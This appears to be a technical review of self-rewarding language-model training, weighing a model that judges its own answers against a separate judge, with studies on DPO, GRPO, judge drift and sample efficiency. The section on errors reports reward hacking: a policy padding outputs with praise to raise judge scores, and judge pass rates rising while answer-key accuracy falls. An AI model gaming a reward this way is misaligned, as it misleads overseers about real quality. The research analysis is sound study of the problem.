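# Should a language model be trained on its own judgements or on another model's? Error propagation and sample efficiency in self-rewarding training

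## How a model is trained on a judge's scores

Self-rewarding training trains a large language model on scores it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question and rates them. A training step then makes the highly rated answers more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. Repeating this cycle can improve the model with very little human labour, but any mistake in the ratings goes straight into training. This is the main argument for having a different model rate the answers. The model in training is the *policy*, whatever rates its answers is the *judge*, and one cycle of answering, judging and training is a *round*.

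Language models took over the role of judge from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then freeze the reward model and train the language model to earn high scores from it. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with a language model's. The model compared answers using about ten written principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on summaries and helpful dialogue, and they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They also tried dropping the reward model and taking scores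 directly from a language model. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model being trained score its own answers.

### One round

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, started from Llama 2 70B, an open model. They trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of rating answers, then continued training it in rounds.

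1. A fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt. Its word choices have some randomness, so the four differed.
3. The same policy, under a different instruction, scored each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times per answer, and the researchers took the average.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a *preference pair*: two answers to one prompt, one marked better. If their scores were equal, the researchers threw the pair away.
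5. A training step moved the policy towards the better answer of each pair.
6. The new policy took over both jobs for the next round.

The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

A judge can score an answer, give a yes-or-no verdict, compare two answers or choose from a longer list (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). Training uses all of these as either a number for each answer or an order between answers.

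### The same four answers under DPO and GRPO

Most experiments in this field use one of two training methods, which treat a judge's scores quite differently. In an invented example, the prompt asks how long a train journey lasts if it starts at 14:40 and ends at 17:15. The right answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. The policy writes four answers, and the judge scores each out of 5. The last two columns show what happens if the judge overrates answer C, perhaps because its long working looks careful.

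| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage | Score, C overrated | GRPO advantage, C overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 h 35 min, with working | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +0.51 |
| B: 2 h 35 min, no working | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | −0.17 |
| C: 3 h 35 min, long working | 2 | −0.45 | 5 | +1.18 |
| D: 2 h 25 min, no working | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.52 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs and does without a separate reward model. With the recipe above, the pair is A over D, and B and C play no part. DPO compares the policy with a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this training began, and minimises

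$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, π_ref(y) is the same for the reference model, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the policy near the reference. The update raises the probability of A and lowers that of D, relative to where they started. It has the most weight when the policy has the order wrong. At the first step the policy and the reference agree, so the bracket is zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 once the bracket reaches 2 in favour of A, and would be about 0.88 at 2 in favour of D. The formula doesn't include the scores, so a win by 4 to 1 trains the policy exactly as a win by 4 to 3 does.

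Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps all four answers. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the answer's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. The older method, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. It usually runs *online*: the policy writes fresh answers after every update, so a round is a single training step. The DeepSeek team sampled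 64 answers per question.

Overrating answer C affects the two methods differently. Under DPO, the pair becomes C over D, which are both wrong, and the correct answers are not used in training. Under GRPO, the update raises C's probability the most and now lowers that of B, a correct answer whose own score has not changed. This happens because GRPO judges each answer's score relative to the others in its group.

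Ties are a separate problem, because even a fairly accurate judge can give answers the same score, which leaves training with no difference to learn from. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, found that a language model scoring from 1 to 10 gave both answers the same rating in 42.78% of pairs, and most scores were around 7 and 8. In GRPO, if every answer in a question's group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the penalty term still changes the policy.

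Neither formula depends on who did the judging. For methods that use preference pairs, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a single training objective that covers human labels, labels from an outside model and labels from the policy itself. The only difference is the function that decides which answer of a pair won. Researchers can therefore change the judge, and with it the training data, while keeping everything else fixed.

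### Two ways for a judge to be separate

People call a judge "separate" from the policy either because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have a different origin or because it stays fixed while the policy changes. A judge can be separate in one sense but not the other. The judge may be the policy itself, a model trained from the same starting model, a model from the same family (models from one developer that share much of their data and method), or a model from another family.

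The judge can stay fixed during training or be updated along with the policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains small policies from Alibaba's Qwen family with a fixed judge, either a larger Qwen model or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates a separate reward model at every step, alongside the policy.

| Origin of the judge's weights | Fixed judge | Updated judge |
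|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Impossible: a fixed judge would be a frozen copy | Yuan and colleagues: Llama 2 70B scores its own answers, round after round |
| Same starting model | Lee and colleagues: for helpful dialogue, the judge is the exact model from which the policy starts | *DeepSeekMath*: the reward model grows from the policy's own 7B base model and gets new training between rounds |
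| Same family | *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*: Qwen2.5-3B scores a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy | Hong and colleagues: a Qwen-based reward model scores a Qwen policy |
| Another family | *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*: GPT-OSS-20B scores Qwen policies | Hong and colleagues: the same Qwen-based reward model scores a Llama policy |

The top right cell is the *shared loop*, in which the policy and judge change together. The fixed judge in the second row is a *frozen copy*. From here on, "separate judge" means a judge in either of the lower two rows, whose weights differ from the policy's from the start.

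Many disputes about self-rewarding confuse the two senses. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline "adapted from the self-rewarding mechanism" of Yuan and colleagues, but the judge in that baseline is a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B. Its results therefore cannot show what happens when the judge learns along with the policy, which was the point of the original. Stranges and Yang isolated the effect of updating the judge by training Llama 3 8B twice with the same starting weights as judge, once kept frozen and once updated with the policy. Against the untrained model, the policy trained with the frozen judge won 52.0% of comparisons, the one trained with the updated judge won 51.3%, and one trained with a judge that chose at random won 49.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

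A judge can also be updated only between training rounds. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for locating things in aerial and satellite images, the policy from each round becomes the judge for the next and stays frozen until that round ends. Over many rounds this resembles a shared loop, because the judge changes along with the policy.

Model size can also confound a comparison between self-judging and separate judging, because separate judges are often much larger than the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge with 27 billion parameters to train a policy with 1.7 billion, and acknowledges that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. Such a gain is real, but it isn't evidence that a judge helps simply because its weights differ from the policy's.

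### Errors, reward hacking and the held-out check

*Random error* has no pattern, so the same answer might get a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that in GRPO, the gap between an answer's score and the group average is the true gap plus the answer's own noise, minus the group's average noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and is as wide as the real spread in quality, an answer one standard deviation better than average in a large group will still score below the average about one time in six, and training will make it less likely. Averaging several judgements of each answer reduces random error.

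*Systematic error* favours or punishes a recognisable kind of answer or question. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared judges in otherwise identical training runs. A Claude Sonnet judge gave higher scores to longer answers, and the resulting policy reached its length limit more often. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states; the policy it trained then declined 98% of new questions of that type. Averaging repeated verdicts does not remove systematic error, because the judge errs in the same direction each time. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), whose judge shares the policy's weights, averages verdicts to reduce noise but still needs a separate penalty against growing leniency. For yes-or-no judges, the usual measure of leniency is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that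 the judge accepts. The systematic error most specific to shared weights is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in true quality. It doesn't require the policy to intend anything, since training reinforces whatever scored well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy trained to predict what a computer environment would return after an action. The policy began to pad its predictions with praise, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and the judge's scores went up.

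The judge's scores cannot show whether the model's answers are really improving, so researchers need a *held-out check*, a measure of true quality that is never used in training, such as an answer key or unit tests for code. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma-3-12B policy trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. In one run, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that matched the answer key fell from 24.2% to 23.4%. The judge's pass rate rose in this way in three of the five runs. Fixed, separate judges can fail in the same way. When Hong and colleagues kept their reward model frozen, its scores climbed to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 58% to below 52%. A second language model is a weaker check than an answer key because it may share the judge's preferences.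 Yuan and colleagues, who relied heavily on GPT-4 for their evaluation, raise this concern about their own results.

### What "sample efficient" can mean

*Sample efficiency* is the rise in true quality per unit of some resource, and claims about it mean little unless the resource is specified. Researchers use four such resources.

Self-rewarding training appears to need very few human labels. Yuan and colleagues began with fewer than 5,000 examples derived from human work, while Bai and colleagues report that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons. Efficiency per prompt depends heavily on how often scores tie, because a prompt whose answers all get the same score contributes nothing. The number of judgements can be large. Yuan and colleagues' recipe takes twelve to produce one preference pair, three for each of four answers. A single pass through DeepSeekMath's 144,000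 training questions, at 64 answers each, would take more than nine million scores, though a small reward model uses far less compute per score than a 70-billion-parameter model that first writes out its reasons.

Efficiency per *training step* is the easiest kind to misread. Stranges and Yang report that, with a frozen judge, their new scoring method cut the training loss 2.95 times as much as ordinary number ratings did over the same number of steps. The win rates were 52.0% and 50.1%, which again did not differ significantly. A faster fall in the loss shows that the policy is fitting the judge's preferences faster, but those preferences may be wrong.

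### The two positions

Those who favour one shared model argue that a frozen judge limits the policy because, according to *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the judge stays at the level of the base model while the policy improves. A judge that improves with the policy could lift that limit, and it requires neither a second model nor new human labels.

Those who favour a separate judge argue that a model is badly placed to catch its own mistakes, and that if it judges itself, each round of training uses the mistakes it missed. A judge with different weights can catch some of those mistakes, and one that stays fixed at least cannot become more lenient as the policy changes.

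## The case for one model as both policy and judge

The argument for a single model starts from the claim that a frozen judge limits training. A reward model learns from human comparisons, so human judgement may limit how well it can rate answers. Yuan and colleagues argued that a model that outperforms people at its tasks would need better feedback than people can give. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *URPO* that freezing the judge creates a "competence mismatch", because the policy keeps improving while the judge stays the same.

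Under GRPO, a fixed judge can stop providing a training signal as the policy improves. Suppose a judge awards one point for each of five criteria. Early in training, four answers might score 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the update favours the last. Once the policy meets all five criteria every time, each answer scores 5 and every advantage is zero, even if some answers are still clearly better than others. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, make this argument against static judges of long research reports. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, make it about written scoring criteria. A judge that raised its standards as the policy improved would give the answers different scores again.

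This argument supports updating the judge, but an updated judge doesn't have to share the policy's weights, and Hong and colleagues' judge did not. In Sheng and colleagues' method, the standard can rise while the model that applies it stays fixed, because the policy writes the scoring criteria and training improves its ability to write them, while a separate frozen model decides whether a piece of reasoning meets them. A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer across several attempts at the same question.

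So the case for shared weights also requires that practice at answering improves judging, and vice versa. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing a report and evaluating one both involve understanding the question, weighing evidence and following a long argument. They also show that language models that write better tend to evaluate better. Training experiments are a better test than this correlation, which is weak evidence because a larger or better-trained model is usually better at both.

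### The founding experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested their Llama 2 70B model after supervised training and after each of the two self-judged rounds. In the table, the win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following in which GPT-4 picks the better answer. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as human raters. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key.

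| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human order | GSM8K | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.94% | 78.7% | 60.27% | 1,092 |
| After the first self-judged round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 59.29% | 1,552 |
| After the second | 20.44% | 81.7% | 57.70% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled with no new human labels. The model also became slightly better at judging, although neither round of training on its own judgements included new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because rating an answer is itself a matter of following instructions, which the model had become better at.

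The seed rating examples improved the judge much more than the self-judged rounds did. A model trained only on the instruction data agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the 1,630 rating examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds raised it by another 3.0. The researchers made the examples by having a model write ratings and keeping those that matched a human ranking. Without the examples, most of the model's scores were 4, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models still improved on the baseline, but they did much worse than those trained with the examples.

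Yuan and colleagues note several caveats. Answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to prefer long answers. They ran only three iterations, counting the supervised one, in a single setting. On AlpacaEval, answers to mathematics and logical reasoning questions hardly improved. Accuracy fell on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it went from 57.51% to 53.13%. It stayed level on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The researchers attribute these results to training prompts that had little to do with such tests, and note that some of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, measure text completion rather than conversation. That may be right, but the large gains were in GPT-4's verdicts, and there were none on the tests with answer keys. Human raters agreed with GPT-4, but they were the researchers themselves and judged only 50 prompts.

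The loop also relied on two other models. Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 steps to help the researchers decide when to stop training. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already trained on a large body of human feedback, wrote the new prompts.

Above all, the experiment had no arm with a separate judge. It shows that a model can learn from its own scores, but not that it learns more from them than from another model's. It also doesn't show how much the updating contributed. Stranges and Yang later tested this on a smaller model and found no significant effect.

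### A direct comparison with a separate judge

Lu and colleagues did run both arrangements. Their shared model trains with GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of data, each with its own source of reward:

- **Mathematics and coding problems.** A program checks the final answer, so no judge is involved.
- **Answers that people or other models have already ranked.** The model scores the answers, and its reward depends on how well its order matches the known one.
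- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight answers, reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Those scores are the rewards.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orders:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here N is the number of answers, s_i is the model's score for answer i, and g_i is its place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. Each pair in the right order adds 1, each pair in the wrong order subtracts 1, and τ is the total divided by the number of pairs. With three answers and one pair in the wrong order, τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The batches leave out open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps, so the model is trained to judge before its own scores are used as rewards.

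In the other arm, Lu and colleagues trained a separate judge on the same ranked answers and then froze it. This judge scored only the open-ended instructions, while a program still checked the mathematics. They repeated the comparison from four starting points. The mathematics column shows the average of six benchmarks.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, shared / separate | Mathematics, shared / separate |
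|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.84 / 42.24 | 35.66 / 32.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 42.36 / 39.38 | 31.83 / 31.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.25 / 36.77 | 39.57 / 39.75 |
| OctoThinker-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 | 41.49 / 36.15 | 27.43 / 26.42 |

The shared model scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on instruction following in all four cases. Its lead in mathematics was 3 points on the main model, 1 point on OctoThinker and close to zero on the other two. The tables have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

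These results are the strongest direct evidence for a shared model, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing, because the two policies were trained on different data. The shared model was trained to rank answers, whereas in the other arm only the judge was trained on the ranked data. A program scored the mathematics in both arms, so the shared model's lead there cannot come from better verdicts on mathematics. It may come from the training in ranking, as Lu and colleagues believe. Testing whether self-judging adds anything would require a third arm, which they did not run, where the policy is trained to rank but an outside judge scores its open-ended answers.

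The ablations, which left out one kind of data at a time, show where the gains come from. RewardBench measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 44.84 | 35.66 | not given |
| No self-scored instructions | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| No mathematics or coding | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| No ranked answers | not given | not given | 62.39 |
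| Separate frozen judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |

The AlpacaEval score of 44.84 and the RewardBench score of 85.15 come from two different models, though the paper's summary gives them as results of one method. The better judge never trained on its own scores, and it followed instructions worse than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval. Its lead over the separate judge therefore shows that a judge benefits from practice at solving problems, which supports transfer between the two skills but isn't evidence for the self-rewarding loop. Lu and colleagues remark that adding reasoning problems should also help someone training a stand-alone reward model.

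Even the benefit from reasoning problems is less clear than the averages suggest. The separate judge did better on RewardBench's reasoning questions, scoring 86.84 to the shared model's 84.88. The shared model made up the difference on deliberately tricky conversations, scoring 73.68 against 63.82. A model trained without any mathematics or coding scored 71.71 on those conversations, so most of that gain doesn't depend on reasoning problems.

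The AlpacaEval score fell by 13 points without the self-scored instructions, so they clearly helped. But the run without them had no open-ended instructions, so it cannot show whether the policy's own scores are better than another judge's.

Removing the ranked answers hurt the judge most, lowering its RewardBench score to 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model starting from scratch cannot teach itself to judge and needs human preference data first. They also see outside data as a safeguard, because a model that learned to judge only from its own output could learn to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge. Their shared model was regularly corrected with outside data, drawn from five preference datasets and about 119,000 problems with checkable answers, so we can infer little from its success about a loop without such data.

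### Does practice at one job help with the other?

There is better evidence that learning to answer improves judging than that learning to judge improves answering. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to say which of two answers people would prefer. Trained on that task alone, it was right 66.49% of the time on held-out human comparisons. When it also learned to write the preferred answers, its accuracy rose to 68.32%. The effect was larger in a 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 66.86% without practice at answering and 72.13% with it. Yuan and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their judge gained 3 points while training only on answers.

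Practice at judging helps answering much less. Yuan and colleagues trained their starting model with and without the rating examples and found the two versions about equally good at following instructions (30.5% wins against 30.9%). Lee, Kim and colleagues made the judging task more detailed by asking for a separate verdict on each of several principles. Judging accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.6%, but the model's win rate when answering fell from 67.4% to 59.3%. They suspect that the extra judging examples crowded out the rest of the training. Adding written reasons for each verdict raised judging accuracy to 84.0% and brought the answering win rate back up to 65.7%, slightly below the original 67.4%.

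Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the same question in *SERL* by training one model, Qwen3-8B, to both answer and judge. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares them in pairs. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and a verdict earns a reward if it agrees with the overall ranking. Training with both rewards raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled to correct for the advantage of long answers, from 52.37% to 59.90%. With only the reward for judging, the rate was 51.47%, slightly lower than before training. With only the reward for answering, it was 54.50%.

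Training the judge added 5.4 points when the policy was also learning from its verdicts, but nothing on its own. Ou and colleagues offer the most likely explanation, which is that a more reliable judge gives the policy better feedback. *JudgeRLVR* (2026), which trains a model first to judge and then to answer, starts from a similar assumption, describing judging as a prerequisite for learning to answer well but not a substitute for it. If better feedback explains the gain, improving a separate judge should also help.

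The transfer from answering to judging doesn't require a shared loop either. A developer can train one model on both tasks, copy it, and freeze the copy as the judge, as Lee, Kim and colleagues do by default. When they used the live policy as judge instead, the win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly lower, at 42.38% against 44.88% with the frozen copy. In their experiment, the benefit of learning both skills was already there at the start, and letting the judge change afterwards added nothing.

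*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) also compares shared and separate weights during training. One model both invented and solved diagnostic problems, such as tracing a fault in a ventilation system to its cause, while a fixed set of rules, not a model, checked each step. The shared model solved 92.67% of the industrial problems with valid reasoning throughout. Using separately trained models for the two roles lowered that score by 3.6 points. A plausible reason is that both tasks use the same causal links, which the model follows from cause to symptoms when inventing a problem and from symptoms to cause when solving it.

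Neither of those roles involves judging, however, so the result supports a shared policy and judge only by analogy. Another comparison in the same study is less favourable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules with a vote among the model's own solutions, the score fell by 13.9 points, whereas it fell by only 4.4 with a separately learned judge of reasoning steps.

In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside the policy. They started an answering model and a critic as copies of the same vision-language model and updated each separately. They trained both to judge using human labels, and used the critic's verdicts to reward the answering model's new answers. At all three model sizes, the answering model became better at judging and answering than the starting model. A policy can therefore learn both skills without sharing weights with its judge,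 but comparing it with the starting model doesn't show whether sharing them would have worked better.

### Memory and the size of the judge

Dropping the separate reward model saves memory. Lee, Kim and colleagues count the model parameters that each method must keep loaded. Standard RLHF needs three models of about the same size: the policy, the frozen reference model and the reward model. Their method needs two, because the reference model is also the judge. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, that saves about 14 gigabytes. This is less than a third of total memory, because the policy also needs space for gradients and other training state, which the count leaves out.

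This saving comes from a frozen copy. A shared loop trained with DPO still needs a reference model, so it would use the same two models. Lu and colleagues need only one model because they drop the penalty for drifting from the reference. They also avoid a separate training run for the reward model, which simplifies the engineering.

Using one model for both jobs also has a drawback, because the judge must be the same size as the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges larger than the policy continued to produce better results according to a stronger reference evaluator, at least when the judges gave verdicts without first writing out their reasoning. A developer who uses a single model gives up that gain, as well as the option of a small judge that takes less compute to run.

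### Is one model faster?

Claims that self-judging is efficient are usually based on comparing a trained model with the same model before training, or with models trained with other forms of self-judging. The table lists what each study held constant.

| Study and comparison | Held equal | Different or not stated | Final evaluator | Length controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: later rounds against the first model | Starting model, human labels | Number of pairs and training steps | GPT-4, a small human check, some answer keys | No |
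| Lu and colleagues: shared against separate judge | Starting model, ranked answers, prompts | Data the policy trained on, total steps, compute | GPT-4o for instructions, answer keys for mathematics | Only by a change to the training formula |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues: frozen copy against RLHF | Starting model, human comparisons | Training algorithm | GPT-4 | No |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues: live policy against frozen copy as judge | Starting model, data, algorithm | Compute | GPT-4 | No |
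| Ou and colleagues: before and after training, and against other self-judging methods | Starting model, no human labels | Training settings, number of judgements | Language models | Yes, in training and on AlpacaEval |
| Zhang and colleagues: shared against separate problem-writer and solver | Starting model, rules for checking | Number of trained parameters | A fixed rule-based scorer that experts checked | Not relevant |

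No study in this report compares a shared judge with a separate one while holding labels, prompts, judged answers, training steps and compute equal. It is therefore unclear whether one model learns faster than two, and the answer may depend on which of these resources is measured.

Self-judging clearly needs few human labels. Yuan and colleagues doubled their model's win rate without adding any, and Ou and colleagues used only prompts. This is an advantage over human feedback, but not over using a frozen copy or another existing model as the judge, since neither needs more labels than a shared loop does. In the one direct comparison, by Lu and colleagues, both arms used the same human preference data.

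Ou and colleagues report the most striking result on training steps, a 7.53-point gain on AlpacaEval after only a few dozen. Across their three tasks, the average gain after 48 steps was 10.33 points. The AlpacaEval result is more convincing than most because answers didn't get longer; their average length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017. But each step requires many judgements, because four answers make six pairs and the model judges each pair four times, giving 24 verdicts per prompt.

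Ou and colleagues also had no separate judge to compare with. They mostly compared their method with other self-judging methods, including Yuan and colleagues' and Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also rates its own ratings. They removed the supervised examples that both of those methods normally start with, to keep outside labels out of the comparison. Yuan and colleagues' method then scored 51.29%, below the untrained model's 52.37%. Since the original experiment had depended heavily on its rating examples, this score is a poor guide to how the full method would have done.

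Using one model as both policy and judge saves memory and avoids the separate training run that a dedicated reward model would need. A judge of a given size still needs the same computation to read and score an answer, whether or not it shares the policy's weights. None of these studies reports total compute for both arrangements.

How the training uses a judge's verdicts seems to matter more than whether the judge shares the policy's weights. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the supervised training data, the model did no better than the baseline, winning 29% of comparisons to the baseline's 30%. When they trained on 3,964 pairs of better and worse answers instead, the model won 49.2% to the baseline's 14.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a similarly large effect from the freshness of the answers. Training on a fixed set of old comparisons gave a win rate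 of 28.57% on AlpacaEval. The rate was 32.03% when the judge compared answers the starting model had written in advance, and 44.88% when it compared new answers from the current policy. That last gain of almost 13 points is about five times the difference between their live and frozen judges, and a separate judge can score fresh answers just as well.

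## The case for a separate judge

In a shared loop, the scores that guide training come from the model that training is changing. The argument against this arrangement has four premises:

1. Training on a judge's scores changes the policy.
2. If the policy is also the judge, training changes the scoring standard too, in a direction that nobody has checked.
3. A judge that training leaves alone keeps one standard. Researchers can then compare scores from different rounds, and they need to measure the judge's errors only once.
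4. A judge whose errors differ from the policy's can reject wrong answers that the policy believes.

The purpose of training is to change the policy, so only the other three premises are in dispute. They support two separate measures, freezing the judge and using a different model as the judge. Freezing keeps the standard fixed, and a frozen copy of the policy does this as well as any other frozen model. Rejecting wrong answers that the policy would accept requires a judge with different errors, whether or not it is frozen.

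| Judge | Keeps one standard? | Can its errors differ from the policy's? |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy (shared loop) | No | Hardly |
| Frozen copy | Yes | Only as far as training moves the policy away from it |
| Separate judge, fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Separate judge, updated | No | Yes |

### How the standard moves in a shared loop

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a small Gemma model on its own verdicts about moral arguments. It notes that training also changes the judge, because the judge and policy share weights.

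Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, give a clear example of how this goes wrong. They trained a model to check answers against a list of criteria, explaining its reasoning and writing YES or NO for each criterion. A copy of the model, which they updated at every step, then read the reasoning and scored it, also with YES or NO. Training made the word YES more likely in the model's verdicts. Because the copy had the same weights, YES became more likely in its scores too, and rewards climbed while accuracy stalled. The researchers describe the score as

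$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

where U is the true quality of the reasoning, B is the model's general tendency to say YES, and ε is noise. Sharing both weights and answer format lets training raise S through B alone. When the copy gave a number from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose along with the reward. The standard can therefore drift without anyone intending it, but in this case a change of format was enough to make the loop useful again.

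Some drift is harmless. If a judge starts scoring every answer half a point higher, GRPO subtracts the extra half point along with the group average, and DPO still gets the same preference pair. Drift is harmful when it favours some answers over others, or when it pushes so many scores to the top of the scale that they tie.

### What freezing the judge achieves

Suppose the average score rises from 3.2 to 3.8 in one round. In a shared loop, the answers may be better or the judge may be more lenient. If J₀ and J₁ are the judge before and after the round, Y₀ and Y₁ are the old and new answers, and a bar marks an average, the rise splits into two parts:

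$$\bar J_1(Y_1) - \bar J_0(Y_0) = \big[\bar J_0(Y_1) - \bar J_0(Y_0)\big] + \big[\bar J_1(Y_1) - \bar J_0(Y_1)\big]$$

The left bracket measures how much the answers improved by the old judge's standard, and the right bracket measures how much that standard changed. If the old judge gives the new answers 3.3 on average, only 0.1 of the 0.6-point rise comes from improvement in the answers. With a frozen judge, the right bracket is zero, apart from random error.

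This makes training easier to monitor, but researchers running a shared loop could also monitor it by saving a copy of the first judge and having it rescore a sample of answers after each round.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, give other reasons for freezing. They train chemistry models on pairs of opposite tasks, such as describing a molecule in words and reconstructing a molecule from a description. The policy writes a description, and a frozen copy of the same model acts as judge. The main part of the reward is how probable the frozen copy finds the original molecule after reading the description:

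$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_{\phi}(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

Here y is the description, x is the molecule written as a string of L symbols, and φ is the frozen weights. A vague description fits many molecules, so the original molecule gets a low probability and the policy gets a low reward.

Kong and colleagues froze the judge partly for efficiency and partly to keep the reward stable. They argue that reinforcement learning works poorly when the reward shifts, because it becomes hard to tell which of the policy's choices earned it. They also wanted an experimental control. With the judge fixed, any gain must come from the policy adapting to the reward, not from two models changing together. Their method suggests another reason to freeze the judge, since two changing copies of the model could settle on a wrong description that the judge still turned back into the right molecule.

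The method raised the share of reaction products that one chemistry model, ChemDFM, predicted exactly from 55.9% to 60.1%, without any labelled reactions. But Kong and colleagues never trained with a judge that changed during a round, so they showed that a frozen judge can work but not that it works better than a changing one. They also refreshed the judge between rounds by making the improved model the judge for the opposite task, and performance on both tasks improved over four repeats. They reasoned that a better model is a more reliable judge, which is also the main argument for a shared loop.

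In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found a possible drawback of never updating the judge. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 9,000 practice integrals, with a frozen copy of the model marking each solution correct or incorrect. They tested it on the 20 problems of the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The trained model reached 43%, 8 points above the base model, and then levelled off. The researchers think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau and suggest updating it, but they didn't test this. On a 20-problem exam, a gain of 8 points is an average of fewer than two extra correct answers.

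In another run, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when they stopped because of the cost. They had also changed the policy, to a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, so the two runs can't show how much the change of judge contributed. The GPT-4o run does show that a judge needn't be better than the policy at solving the problems, since GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the exam.

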